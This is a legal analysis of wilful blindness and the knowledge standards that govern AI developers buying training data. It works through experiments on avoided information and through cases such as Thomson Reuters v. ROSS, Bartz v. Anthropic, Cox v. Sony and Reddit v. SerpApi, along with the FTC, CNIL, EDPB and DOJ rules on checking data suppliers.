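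In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch replies that people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before doing something that may harm others. The ostrich breaches this duty and also takes a serious risk with other people's interests. In bad cases, the two wrongs together show as little concern for others as knowing misconduct would. It matters little that the manager would have cancelled had she known, because she made sure she would not find out. But Sarch's reply covers only cases where the failure to inquire is serious enough, so it supports a narrower doctrine than the one courts apply.

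That seems about right for data purchases. A manager who could have settled the matter with one email has little to complain about. It is harder to blame a manager in the same way if she could only have checked by tracing millions of documents through two compilers who had deleted the source of each one. But Sarch's argument doesn't answer Kennedy's complaint. Even if a wilfully blind person deserves the same punishment as someone who knows, it might be up to legislators rather than judges to extend the word "knowingly" to cover her.

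### Experiments on avoided information

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested whether people avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In their basic game, one participant chose between two options. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. Of the 19 choosers, 74% took B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

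Another group of 32 saw only their own payments, still $6 for A and $5 for B. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Choosers could click a button to find out which, for free, but 44% did not. Among those whose hidden payments matched the basic game, only 38% chose the fair option.

These were small groups of students playing for a few dollars, but the finding has held up. Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of such experiments. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters provided the information. People who chose to find out also behaved more generously than people who were told without asking.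 This suggests that the more selfish participants tended to choose ignorance, although some who didn't click were presumably just inattentive.

The 15.6 points matter to the philosophical dispute because they suggest that ostriches are fairly common. Some people act selfishly when they can avoid knowing, though they would have acted well if told. A rule that gave them the information would change what they do, which is an argument for compulsory checks regardless of how much blame they deserve.

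The experiments also reveal a weakness in the legal test. The choosers knew they had a 50% chance of harming the stranger, and for many of them this was reason enough not to look. An even chance is probably not a "high probability" under *Global-Tech*, so most of these people would not count as wilfully blind. A data buyer with similar instincts would stop asking well before becoming suspicious enough for the doctrine to apply. Companies may behave differently from students. They have lawyers who tell them to ask, but they also have more money at stake than the students' one dollar.

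### Three purchases

Imagine that three AI labs each buy the same archive of customer-support emails from a broker. Someone stole the emails from a software company, and a statute forbids buying data that the buyer knows is stolen.

The first lab's staff are in a hurry, the files are useful, and nobody thinks to ask where the emails came from. Because nobody suspects theft, the lab isn't wilfully blind under either the American or the English test. Any sensible buyer would have asked, but failing to ask is negligence, perhaps gross negligence, which the statute does not cover.

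At the second lab, an engineer notices that the price is a tenth of what similar archives cost and that the software company is still in business. She warns the head of data in writing that the files may be stolen and suggests calling the company. He tells her to drop it. An English court would have to decide whether her suspicion was specific and well grounded, which it seems to be, and why he refused. He had blind-eye knowledge if he refused because he did not want to hear the answer, but not if he thought she was wrong or was too busy.

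An American court would require more. The head of data would need to have believed that theft was highly probable, and a low price alone might only have alerted him to a risk. The engineer's belief doesn't settle this, since she did not decide to avoid the truth. A prosecutor could try to combine her suspicion with his order, relying on *Bank of New England*, but it would be safer to prove that he read her message and found it convincing. His lawyer would argue that telling someone to drop a question is mere indifference, but the head of data stopped an inquiry that was about to begin, which looks rather like a deliberate action.

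The third lab asks the broker where the emails came from, and the broker replies only, "All our data is lawfully obtained." The lab buys the archive. If its staff believed the reply, they have a defence under both the Model Penal Code and the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, even if believing it was foolish. If they thought the reply was probably false and asked only to have an answer on record, the exchange may count against them, as the letter from Pentalpha's lawyer did against Pentalpha. To prove that they thought it was probably false, a prosecutor would have to rely on the lab's emails, its treatment of other suppliers, and what its staff said to one another when the reply arrived.

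The third case is probably the most common, because the standard warranty in a data contract is a thin answer of this kind. Everyone in the trade accepts that warranty, so a court would find it hard to infer that a buyer who accepted it did not believe it.

### Records of suspicion

Lawsuits over pirated books have made some internal messages of this kind public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Filings that became public in early 2025 quote an engineer who said that torrenting (sharing files between users' computers) from a company laptop didn't feel right. Another document describes Library Genesis, a large pirate collection, as a dataset "we know to be pirated" and warns that press coverage of its use could weaken Meta's position with regulators. According to another message, the team received approval to use the collection after raising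 the matter with "MZ", whom the plaintiffs take to be Mark Zuckerberg. One proposed safeguard was to remove files clearly marked as pirated or stolen.

The messages are evidence, but the plaintiffs' interpretation of them is an allegation. The court's decision on the training claim did not depend on the messages. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on whether training on the 13 plaintiffs' books was fair use, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. Neither side disputed that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria doubted that bad faith mattered much to fair use, and he did not yet decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while torrenting them.

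*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* is an even blunter example, though the account so far comes only from the plaintiffs' pleading. In an amended complaint of January 2026, the plaintiffs, who are authors, allege that an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia contacted Anna's Archive, a site that gathers pirate collections, about using its books for training. They say the site warned Nvidia that it had acquired its collections illegally and asked whether the employee had internal permission to proceed. Managers allegedly approved within a week. Nvidia has defended its use of books as fair use.

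If these accounts are accurate, wilful blindness isn't needed to establish either company's knowledge, because its staff actually knew. The court in *Bartz* found the same of Anthropic's download of Books3. Kennedy predicted something like this in his *Global-Tech* dissent, where he said that the facts supporting wilful blindness are often good evidence of actual knowledge. The doctrine is most useful where the record doesn't establish actual knowledge, for example because a worried message is followed by an instruction to discuss it by phone.

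Such records may also become rarer. Companies have now seen candid messages quoted in court filings, and the easiest response is to write fewer of them. An employee who raises a concern in writing protects the public but also creates evidence of what the employer knew. A firm that wants to avoid liability for that knowledge therefore has a reason to discourage the people who would notice a bad dataset.

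### The buyer who does not care

Every version of the doctrine requires a suspicion. It penalises a buyer who then avoids an answer, but it places no general duty on buyers to investigate. A British tax case from July 2026, the Upper Tribunal's *Opus Labour Services Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), involved a buyer who had failed to investigate but had not deliberately avoided an answer.

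Opus supplied workers to remove asbestos from building sites and bought payroll services from other companies. A British business can normally reclaim the value added tax (VAT) it pays its suppliers. Some suppliers charge the tax but never pass it on to the tax authority, HMRC, which then refunds money it did not receive. Opus dealt with five fraudulent suppliers one after another, the first from May 2018 and the fifth from May 2019, and often paid them around £20,000 a week.

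Opus's sole director, Jason Giller, checked very little. Opus had no contract with four of the five suppliers, and its contract with the fifth wrongly had Opus providing services to the supplier. The fifth supplier had found Giller on LinkedIn, and he did not look up its directors, accounts or bank details. Even so, the first tribunal to hear the case found that he did not know about the fraud and, "with some reservations", that he did not have blind-eye knowledge of it either. It described his approach as "simply not caring" whether the suppliers were fraudsters.

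Opus lost because the VAT rule also covers a buyer who *should have known* that its purchase was connected with fraud. Giller argued that neither his accountant nor HMRC had told him which checks he had to make. The first tribunal said that routine checks were "commercial common sense", and the Upper Tribunal dismissed his appeal. He would not have lost under a rule that required actual or blind-eye knowledge, because he was merely indifferent.

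Even if a rule includes "should have known", a buyer still can't tell from it what to check. In VAT cases, HMRC can prove that a buyer should have known about fraud by showing that fraud was the only reasonable explanation for the deal. The Upper Tribunal held that this is not the only way to prove it. But it isn't enough that the buyer should have realised that fraud was more likely than not. A buyer learns which checks would have been enough only after a tribunal has gone through the transactions one by one. Giller had five suppliers to ask about, whereas a developer who buys a merged dataset may have thousands of sources and no list of their names.

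## Whether buying through an intermediary shields the buyer

Giller lost because the VAT rule covers buyers who should have known. A developer that buys training data is subject to several rules, which require different levels of knowledge. If an intermediary keeps the developer from learning that the data was stolen, the developer has a good defence to a charge of receiving stolen goods, because the prosecutor must prove that it knew of the theft. Its ignorance is no defence to a copyright claim, which the owner can win without proving that the developer knew anything.

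| Claim under US law | What the buyer must have known | What else its state of mind affects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | Nothing | Statutory damages are normally $750 to $30,000 per work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful |
| Circumventing an access control | Nothing, in a civil case | A court may reduce damages if the buyer had no reason to think it was breaking the law |
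| Misappropriating a trade secret (18 U.S.C. 1839) | That the secret was improperly obtained or passed on, or facts that gave it reason to know this | A court may add up to twice the ordinary damages if the buyer acted wilfully and maliciously |
| Receiving stolen goods that have crossed a state line (18 U.S.C. 2315) | That the goods were stolen | Nothing further, since an ignorant buyer commits no crime |

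Ignorance can still greatly reduce what a copyright infringer owes. If a purchased dataset contains 100,000 registered books, statutory damages range from $75 million at the ordinary minimum to $15 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Courts treat reckless disregard as wilful, so a buyer who dismissed a warning risks an award near the maximum.

Each claim also requires the buyer to have done something, such as copying a work or getting past a block. A supplier can do some of these things for the buyer, including all the scraping, but a developer that trains on the scraped text has to copy it onto its own machines.

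### The memos in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence was a startup that built a legal search engine. A user typed a question in plain English and got back passages from judicial opinions. ROSS had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, contains similar material. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. ROSS asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

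ROSS then paid a legal research company, LegalEase Solutions, more than a million dollars for about 25,000 memos. LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global. Each memo had a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase gave the drafters a guide to turning Westlaw headnotes into questions, but told them not to copy and paste. For a time, it also used a bot to scrape text. Thomson Reuters called the results headnotes with question marks at the end. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos also reproduced much of the Westlaw editors' work in matching headnotes to passages.

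The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, considered three ways in which ROSS might be liable. Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, sent all three to a jury, but his reasons show how differently they treat a buyer:

- Direct liability rested on ROSS's own copying. It had put the memos on its servers, moved them into its machine-learning system and made more copies on employees' computers. ROSS did not contest this theory. Thomson Reuters still had to show that the memos themselves copied protected text, because "making a copy of a non-copy is not copyright infringement".
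- Contributory liability required ROSS to have known that LegalEase was infringing. Knowing that LegalEase used Westlaw was not enough, since anyone would expect a legal researcher to use it.
- Vicarious liability required a financial interest in the copying and the practical ability to control it. ROSS plainly had the interest. On control, it offered evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement.

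Thomson Reuters also accused ROSS of inducing LegalEase to break Westlaw's terms of use, which ban bots and password sharing. That claim depends on what ROSS, as the buyer, knew about LegalEase's contract. There was evidence that a ROSS executive had posed as an individual practitioner to see Westlaw's terms, but ROSS said it had never seen LegalEase's own agreement. Bibas left this question to a jury as well.

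In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Bibas (2025) changed his mind about much of the copyright claim before the trial. He compared 2,830 headnotes, one by one, with the matching questions and judicial opinions. For 2,243 of them, he thought the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. He held that ROSS had directly infringed these, subject to checking that the copyrights were still in force, and that its use was not fair. He left his earlier rulings on contributory and vicarious liability unchanged.

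ROSS also pleaded that any infringement was innocent. Bibas replied that innocence can only reduce damages, and cannot do even that if the original carries a copyright notice, as Westlaw's headnotes do. He did not discuss whether the memos carried one. The Fifth Circuit had taken a similar approach in *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010). A teenager had downloaded song files that carried no notice, but the court found it enough that the published CDs had one. A buyer's defence may therefore gain little from a supplier stripping out copyright notices.

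The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

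The ruling does not establish that a developer is responsible for its vendors' copying. According to a footnote, ROSS did not dispute for the appeal that LegalEase's and Morae's acts were attributable to it, or that they had copied headnotes, so the Third Circuit did not need to decide either point. The district court did not resolve a real dispute about attribution either, because ROSS had not contested the direct theory and the theories about LegalEase's conduct had not yet gone to a jury.

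The uncontested theory is probably the greater risk for other developers. Any company that trains on bought files copies them much as ROSS did. It may have a better fair-use argument, especially if it doesn't compete with the source. Bibas also stressed that ROSS's system did not generate text. But the argument would have to be about what the company did with the files, because buying them from someone else is no defense to a claim about its own copies.

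### Acquisition and training in Bartz v. Anthropic

Fair use can excuse one copy of a book but not another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup looked separately at how Anthropic got its books and what it did with them. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including those in Books3. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

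Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use because the models learned from the books to produce something different. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since it destroyed each printed copy and kept only one digital copy. But he did not excuse its library of pirated books, which Anthropic had meant to keep indefinitely whether or not it trained on them. Later buying a copy of a book it had pirated did not remove its liability for pirating it, though it might lower the damages.

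The parties settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on the pirated library. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works from the two catalogued pirate libraries at a little over $3,000 each, which is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Judge Alsup's separation of acquisition from training, and other judges may not follow it. Two days after his order, Judge Chhabria held in *Kadrey v. Meta* that a court should judge a download in light of its ultimate purpose, which in Meta's case was training.

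If a broker had downloaded the pirate libraries and sold them to Anthropic on hard drives, Anthropic would still have copied the books into a permanent library, and Alsup's objection to keeping such a library would apply. A developer might do better if it loaded the text only for a particular training run and deleted it afterwards, because it could then argue that every copy it made was a training copy. Alsup doubted that this kind of argument could excuse someone who pirated books that were on sale, but his case did not involve a buyer whose broker had done the pirating.

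### Liability for the supplier's copying after Cox v. Sony

A developer may also be liable for copies that its supplier made. In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed one basis for such liability, contributory infringement, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers despite repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, and the Supreme Court then reversed that finding.

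Under the new rule, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe and continuing to serve them is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

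Data brokers benefit from the Cox ruling, though less than internet providers do. An archive of web text has many lawful uses, so a broker that merely knows some customers will infringe is probably not liable for contributory infringement. But Cox only carried other people's files, while a broker usually makes and distributes its own copies, and either act can be direct infringement.

The decision undercuts the test that Bibas used in 2023, which asked whether ROSS knew of LegalEase's infringement and contributed to it. A developer that tells a scraping firm to fetch every article behind a newspaper's paywall may well be inducing infringement, but one that orders a billion words of news and asks no questions probably isn't, even if it has a good idea where the words will come from. Wilful blindness adds little because, under *Global-Tech*, it can substitute for knowledge, and knowledge is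 no longer enough. A court could still decide that *Cox* protects companies that provide a service to the public but not a customer that pays for the infringing copies.

Vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, can make auditing a supplier riskier for a developer than staying away. It requires control and a financial interest, but not knowledge. A developer that specifies its vendor's sources, inspects the work and can order changes has more control than one that simply takes delivery, and so a greater risk of being held liable for the vendor's copying. ROSS's best evidence that it lacked control was that LegalEase would not let it supervise closely.

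### Scraped search results

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), separately forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Plaintiffs like this rule because the bypassing is itself the violation, so a defendant may not be able to defend itself by arguing that the later copying was fair use. Statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total can grow quickly when a machine makes millions of requests.

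Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, but not to Perplexity, which makes an AI answer engine. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) alleged that the data companies could not scrape its site directly, so they disguised their machines as ordinary users and took its posts from Google's search results. It alleged that they collected almost three billion result pages in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also said that it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours.

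Perplexity replied that it had not broken into anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), the company argued that the provision has no secondary liability and that merely buying scraped data cannot violate it. The argument is strong for a true buyer of data, since the provision forbids circumventing a measure and does not mention buying what somebody else obtained that way.

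Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims proceed on July 31, 2026, without having to reject that argument in general. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, explains that one part of section 1201 covers those who supply circumvention tools, such as SerpApi, and another covers those who use them. Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity was a user of a tool SerpApi sold it, because Perplexity set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself".

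The barrier was SearchGuard, a Google system that tries to tell people from bots and keep the bots out. The defendants said it could not "control access" to pages that any person can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also accepted that Reddit might have lost money, since a company that can get Reddit's posts through SerpApi has less reason to buy a licence.

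This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Judge Engelmayer took Reddit's allegations as true and decided only whether they could support a claim. Even so, the reasoning leaves a gap for developers that buy finished files. A developer that sends live queries through a search API may be circumventing a block with each one. If it buys a file of the same pages instead, the supplier has chosen the parameters and run the queries. Developers could respond by buying existing files, which would put them further from the source and leave them knowing less about it. But Engelmayer also let a civil conspiracy claim go forward, based on an alleged agreement to circumvent, and a buyer that ordered a file knowing how the supplier would get it could face a similar claim.

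A different judge, in California, dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same system less than two weeks before the Reddit ruling, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Section 1201 protects barriers that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and other people own most of what appears in Google's search results. The outcomes differed because Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit described the terms of its agreement with Google, including the uses it prohibited and a duty to guard against unauthorised access. Engelmayer found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to put up barriers.

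These decisions would not help every website owner. In December 2025 another judge on Engelmayer's court held that ignoring robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, does not violate the anti-circumvention rules. A site that only posts a request has no barrier to bypass, so its owner would have to rely on copyright or contract.

### The suits that call Brave a fence

Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, also sells AI companies access to its search index of more than 30 billion pages. On November 2, 2026, the New York Times sued Brave in Manhattan. Three other papers, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News, brought their own suit the same day. The three papers' complaint compares Brave to a burglar and to "an AI 'fence' that sells stolen content" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers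 sue Brave*). They say Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, so websites cannot block it by name. Their claims include direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement, and circumvention.

Both complaints name the same five customers: Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that none of them is a defendant. The three papers do allege that at least one customer used the data for training, quoting a 2023 blog post in which Brave wrote that Anthropic had used its search service to train Claude 2. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, said "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate", which is on its face a complaint about buyers.

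Brave had not responded publicly when the suits were filed, and no court has ruled on them. Brave is already in litigation with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, over similar accusations. Stempel (2026) reports that Brave sued first, asking a court to declare its practices legal, and News Corp countersued in July 2026.

The publishers have not explained why they left the customers out, but they have some legal reason to start with the seller. If Brave got past any barriers, it did so when its crawler built the index. A customer's query searches Brave's own copy, so the reasoning used against Perplexity in the Reddit case would not easily apply to the customer. The customers may still be liable for copies they made themselves, though they could argue fair use. Suing only Brave also avoids separate arguments about what each of the five customers did with the text. The Times has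 sued Perplexity separately.

*Cox* makes the contributory claim against Brave harder to win. Brave's search service has obvious lawful uses, so the publishers will probably have to prove inducement. They can point to marketing that offers the service for training language models, though training is not always infringement.

### Stolen goods and copied files

A fence buys stolen goods and resells them, and a customer who knowingly buys them commits a crime. The Supreme Court made the comparison with a fence harder to apply to copied works in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling had shipped thousands of bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines. Prosecutors charged him with, among other things, transporting goods that were "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". They based this charge on the records containing songs that Dowling had no permission to use, and did not rely on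 any theft of the vinyl or the master tapes.

The Court reversed those convictions by six votes to three. It reasoned that copyright infringement, unlike theft, does not deprive the owner of the work or the copyright, and only interferes with the right to control copying. Congress had also written separate criminal penalties for infringement, which the majority thought unlikely if the law on stolen goods already applied. The statute on receiving stolen goods uses much the same language, so a developer that knowingly buys a pirated corpus does not receive stolen goods merely because the copies infringe.

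Even data taken from a company's computers may fall outside the statute. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit reversed the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code to a server in Germany. The statute would have covered a stolen hard drive, but the court held that the code was not "goods, wares, or merchandise" because it was intangible when he took it. An English court reached a similar result in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), holding that a student who had borrowed an exam paper and read it before the exam was not guilty of stealing the information in it.

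The three labs in the earlier example faced a statute against buying data that the buyer knows is stolen. The United States has a similar law for trade secrets. 18 U.S.C. 1832 makes it a crime to buy a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, if the buyer also intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that the owner will be harmed. Stolen support emails would count only if they contained trade secrets, and a forum post that anyone can read would not count.

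### Trade secrets that reach the buyer second-hand

Civil trade secret law reaches further, because "reason to know" is enough. A company misappropriates a secret by acquiring it with reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft or bribery. It also does so by using a secret without consent, with reason to know that the secret came "from or through" a person who had stolen it or had a duty to protect it. The phrase "from or through" covers a buyer several firms away from the original breach.

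The clinics would be the likely plaintiffs in the case of the startup that made software for them, since the startup can hardly complain about the use of a Slack archive it chose to sell. But if clinics had shared their pricing or plans in confidence, the startup had a duty to protect that information and breached it by selling the archive through which the developer obtained the secrets. The clinics would have to show that the information was valuable because it was secret and that they had taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. They could then argue that folders named after customers should have prompted the developer to ask about confidentiality.

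Under the statute, the buyer's knowledge matters at the time of use as well as at the time of purchase. If a developer buys an archive innocently in March, receives a convincing letter in April from a company whose secrets are in the archive, and trains on them in May, it can no longer rely on its innocence in March. The position is less clear if the developer finished training before the letter came. The company would argue that the developer uses the secrets whenever it runs the model, and the developer would argue that it used them only once, when it trained.

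A California appeals court decision, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), gives developers some support. Intel had bought software from a firm that had allegedly built it with Silvaco's stolen source code. The court held that Intel did not use the secret by running the finished program, just as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe. By that reasoning, a lab that trains an agent in one of Surge AI's practice environments might be in Intel's position if it never sees the company files behind the environment. A lab that trains directly on the files seems closer to using the secret itself. The comparison with Intel is also weaker if the environment shows the agent the original emails, because the secret then reaches the lab in readable form.

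OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for real documents from their past and current jobs, which is harder for the buyer to defend. A former employer could argue that anyone who asks thousands of people for genuine work files has reason to know that some will send confidential ones. OpenAI would point to its instruction to remove confidential material first. Whether that was enough might depend on how often confidential files arrived anyway and what OpenAI did when it found them.

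## Existing duties to check data suppliers

Trade secret law doesn't list the checks a buyer must make, so a court would decide afterwards whether OpenAI's instruction to its contractors was enough. A few regulators have written such lists in advance. Nearly all of these lists concern personal data, and the most detailed bind only a handful of companies that had already got into trouble.

### Supplier checks in FTC orders

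No general US statute requires a company to investigate where its data came from. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has instead imposed that duty in settlements with firms that trade in phone-location data. It relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

The case against Mobilewalla, a data broker based in Georgia, best shows what the FTC considers too little checking. Mobilewalla bought location data from other brokers and collected it from online advertising auctions. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), its contracts told suppliers to obey the law but did not specifically require consumers' consent. Mobilewalla assessed each new supplier with a questionnaire and reviewed the disclosures in three to five apps, although some suppliers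 drew on thousands. It did not check later whether the apps had changed their disclosures.

A buyer who checks five apps is likely to detect only widespread misconduct. If one app in twenty collects locations without consent, a random sample of five will include none of these apps about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A buyer who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one would have to check 59 apps, and that may not be enough if the supplier chooses them.

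The FTC's final 20-year order against Mobilewalla requires a "Supplier Assessment Program". Mobilewalla must assess each supplier within 30 days of signing a data-sharing agreement, and then every year, to confirm that consumers agreed to the collection, use and sharing of their location. It must keep the suppliers' answers and stop using data for which consumers have not consented. The order sets no sample size. Because the first assessment can take place up to 30 days after signing, Mobilewalla can receive data before anyone has checked it.

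The FTC put similar programmes into its orders against X-Mode and InMarket, both announced in January 2024, but differences in wording could matter. The InMarket *Decision and Order* bars the company from using data if it was "unable to confirm" consent, so a missing record is enough to make the data unusable. Mobilewalla could argue that a missing record does not prove that consumers refused. InMarket's duty is narrower in scope, though, because it covers only data from apps that contain InMarket's own code.

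Mobilewalla's order defines a supplier as a third party from whom Mobilewalla acquires location data, which means the next firm up the chain. But the consumers whose consent it must confirm may be several firms away. A promise from the next firm is unlikely to satisfy the FTC, which accused X-Mode of relying mainly on contracts for consent. The FTC called contractual provisions "without additional safeguards" insufficient to protect privacy in *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024), and repeated the point in its case against another broker, Gravy Analytics. A broker that buys from brokers therefore needs some evidence from the apps themselves, though the orders don't specify how to get it.

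These orders bind only the companies they name. A company that breaches one can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. An AI developer that buys the same location records does not have to run a supplier programme, although the FTC could accuse it of the same unfair practice. Courts have hardly tested that theory, because the companies settled. The broker Kochava initially contested the case, and in May 2023 a judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint for failing to allege that Kochava's sales created a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC amended its complaint, and Kochava settled in May 2026 on terms that include a supplier programme, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The FTC would probably find it harder to prove harm if a developer had used the records only to train a model, because the developer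 would not be selling a list of visits to a clinic.

### Buying datasets and models in Europe

The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, has published something close to a checklist for AI developers. The CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to training datasets that contain personal data. A developer may not reuse a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one from a data leak. The CNIL recommends checking that:

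- the dataset's description names the source of the data;
- the dataset is not obviously the product of a crime, and no authority has ordered its deletion or banned its use;
- no clear doubt remains about its lawfulness, which includes having adequate documentation of how someone collected it;
- it contains no sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, unless further checks establish that using them is lawful.

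The Hugging Face card for Books3 had a placeholder in the field for how the data was collected, so it would probably not have satisfied this list. But the CNIL does not expect an in-depth investigation of every public dataset, and minor breaches by the compiler do not rule out reuse.

The CNIL expects more of a developer that gets data directly from a broker, because it thinks a buyer that can ask its supplier to clear up doubts will find it harder to plead ignorance. It recommends a contract that records the data's source, the legal basis for collecting it and what the people concerned were told. Under vicarious liability in American copyright law, by contrast, supervising a supplier closely can increase the buyer's risk of liability.

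According to the CNIL, a developer that relies on consent collected by someone else must be able to produce evidence of it, and even a good contract obliging the supplier to obtain consent is not evidence. The CNIL bases this on its June 2023 decision to fine the advertising company Criteo €40 million. The FTC reached much the same conclusion about contracts under quite different laws.

The CNIL also warns that anyone who downloads a manifestly illegal dataset may commit the offence of concealment, France's version of receiving stolen goods. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a €375,000 fine. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew the dataset had a criminal origin, so wilful blindness could matter here too. An American prosecutor would have trouble bringing the equivalent charge after the decisions in *Dowling* and *Aleynikov*.

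A company can also acquire a finished model instead of a dataset. This may not avoid the problem, because the model may have memorised personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, addresses this case in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The opinion tells authorities to consider whether the company made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model by unlawfully processing personal data. Relevant factors include the source of the data and whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when using the model poses greater risks to the people whose data went into it.

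Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data-protection law. The European Data Protection Board lets authorities take that declaration into account but does not treat it as conclusive. A buyer who checked only the declaration would therefore have a weak defence if the training data turned out to come from a well-publicised breach.

There is a large exception for models that retain no personal data. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of such a model, and the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect its later use. An authority may still penalise the developer for the training, but a company that acquires the model can run it. Someone has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous. If they do, training has cut the legal connection between the product and the unlawful data behind it, which relabelling cannot do.

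### The Data Security Program

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program regulates where data goes rather than where it came from. It implements a 2024 executive order meant to keep sensitive data about Americans away from certain foreign governments. The rule, published as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), applies to bulk data even if names have been removed. The thresholds for bulk data are 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations and 10,000 people for health records.

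Without a licence from the Justice Department, an American company may not knowingly sell or license such data to China, Russia or another "country of concern", or to a "covered person", such as a company mostly owned by a firm from one of these countries. If it sells to another foreign buyer, the contract must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to a country of concern or a covered person, and the American seller must report any violations it learns of or suspects.

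Other transactions are legal if the American company takes precautions. For example, an AI lab that hires a Chinese-owned annotation vendor to label the medical records of 20,000 Americans must meet federal security requirements and run a compliance programme. *Due diligence for restricted transactions* (CustomsMobile, 2025) requires the programme to verify and log the types and volumes of data and the identity of the parties. An officer or another employee responsible for compliance must certify the written policy every year. The lab also needs an independent audit for each year in which it does such business, and must keep the report for ten years.

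"Knowingly" covers what a person actually knew or "reasonably should have known" (constructive knowledge), so a lab cannot protect itself by avoiding questions about who owns a vendor. In one of the rule's examples, an American developer trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and sells subscriptions to covered persons. The chatbot can reproduce the data when prompted. The developer violates the rule because it knew or should have known that subscribers could extract the data, even though the licence contains no terms on access to it.

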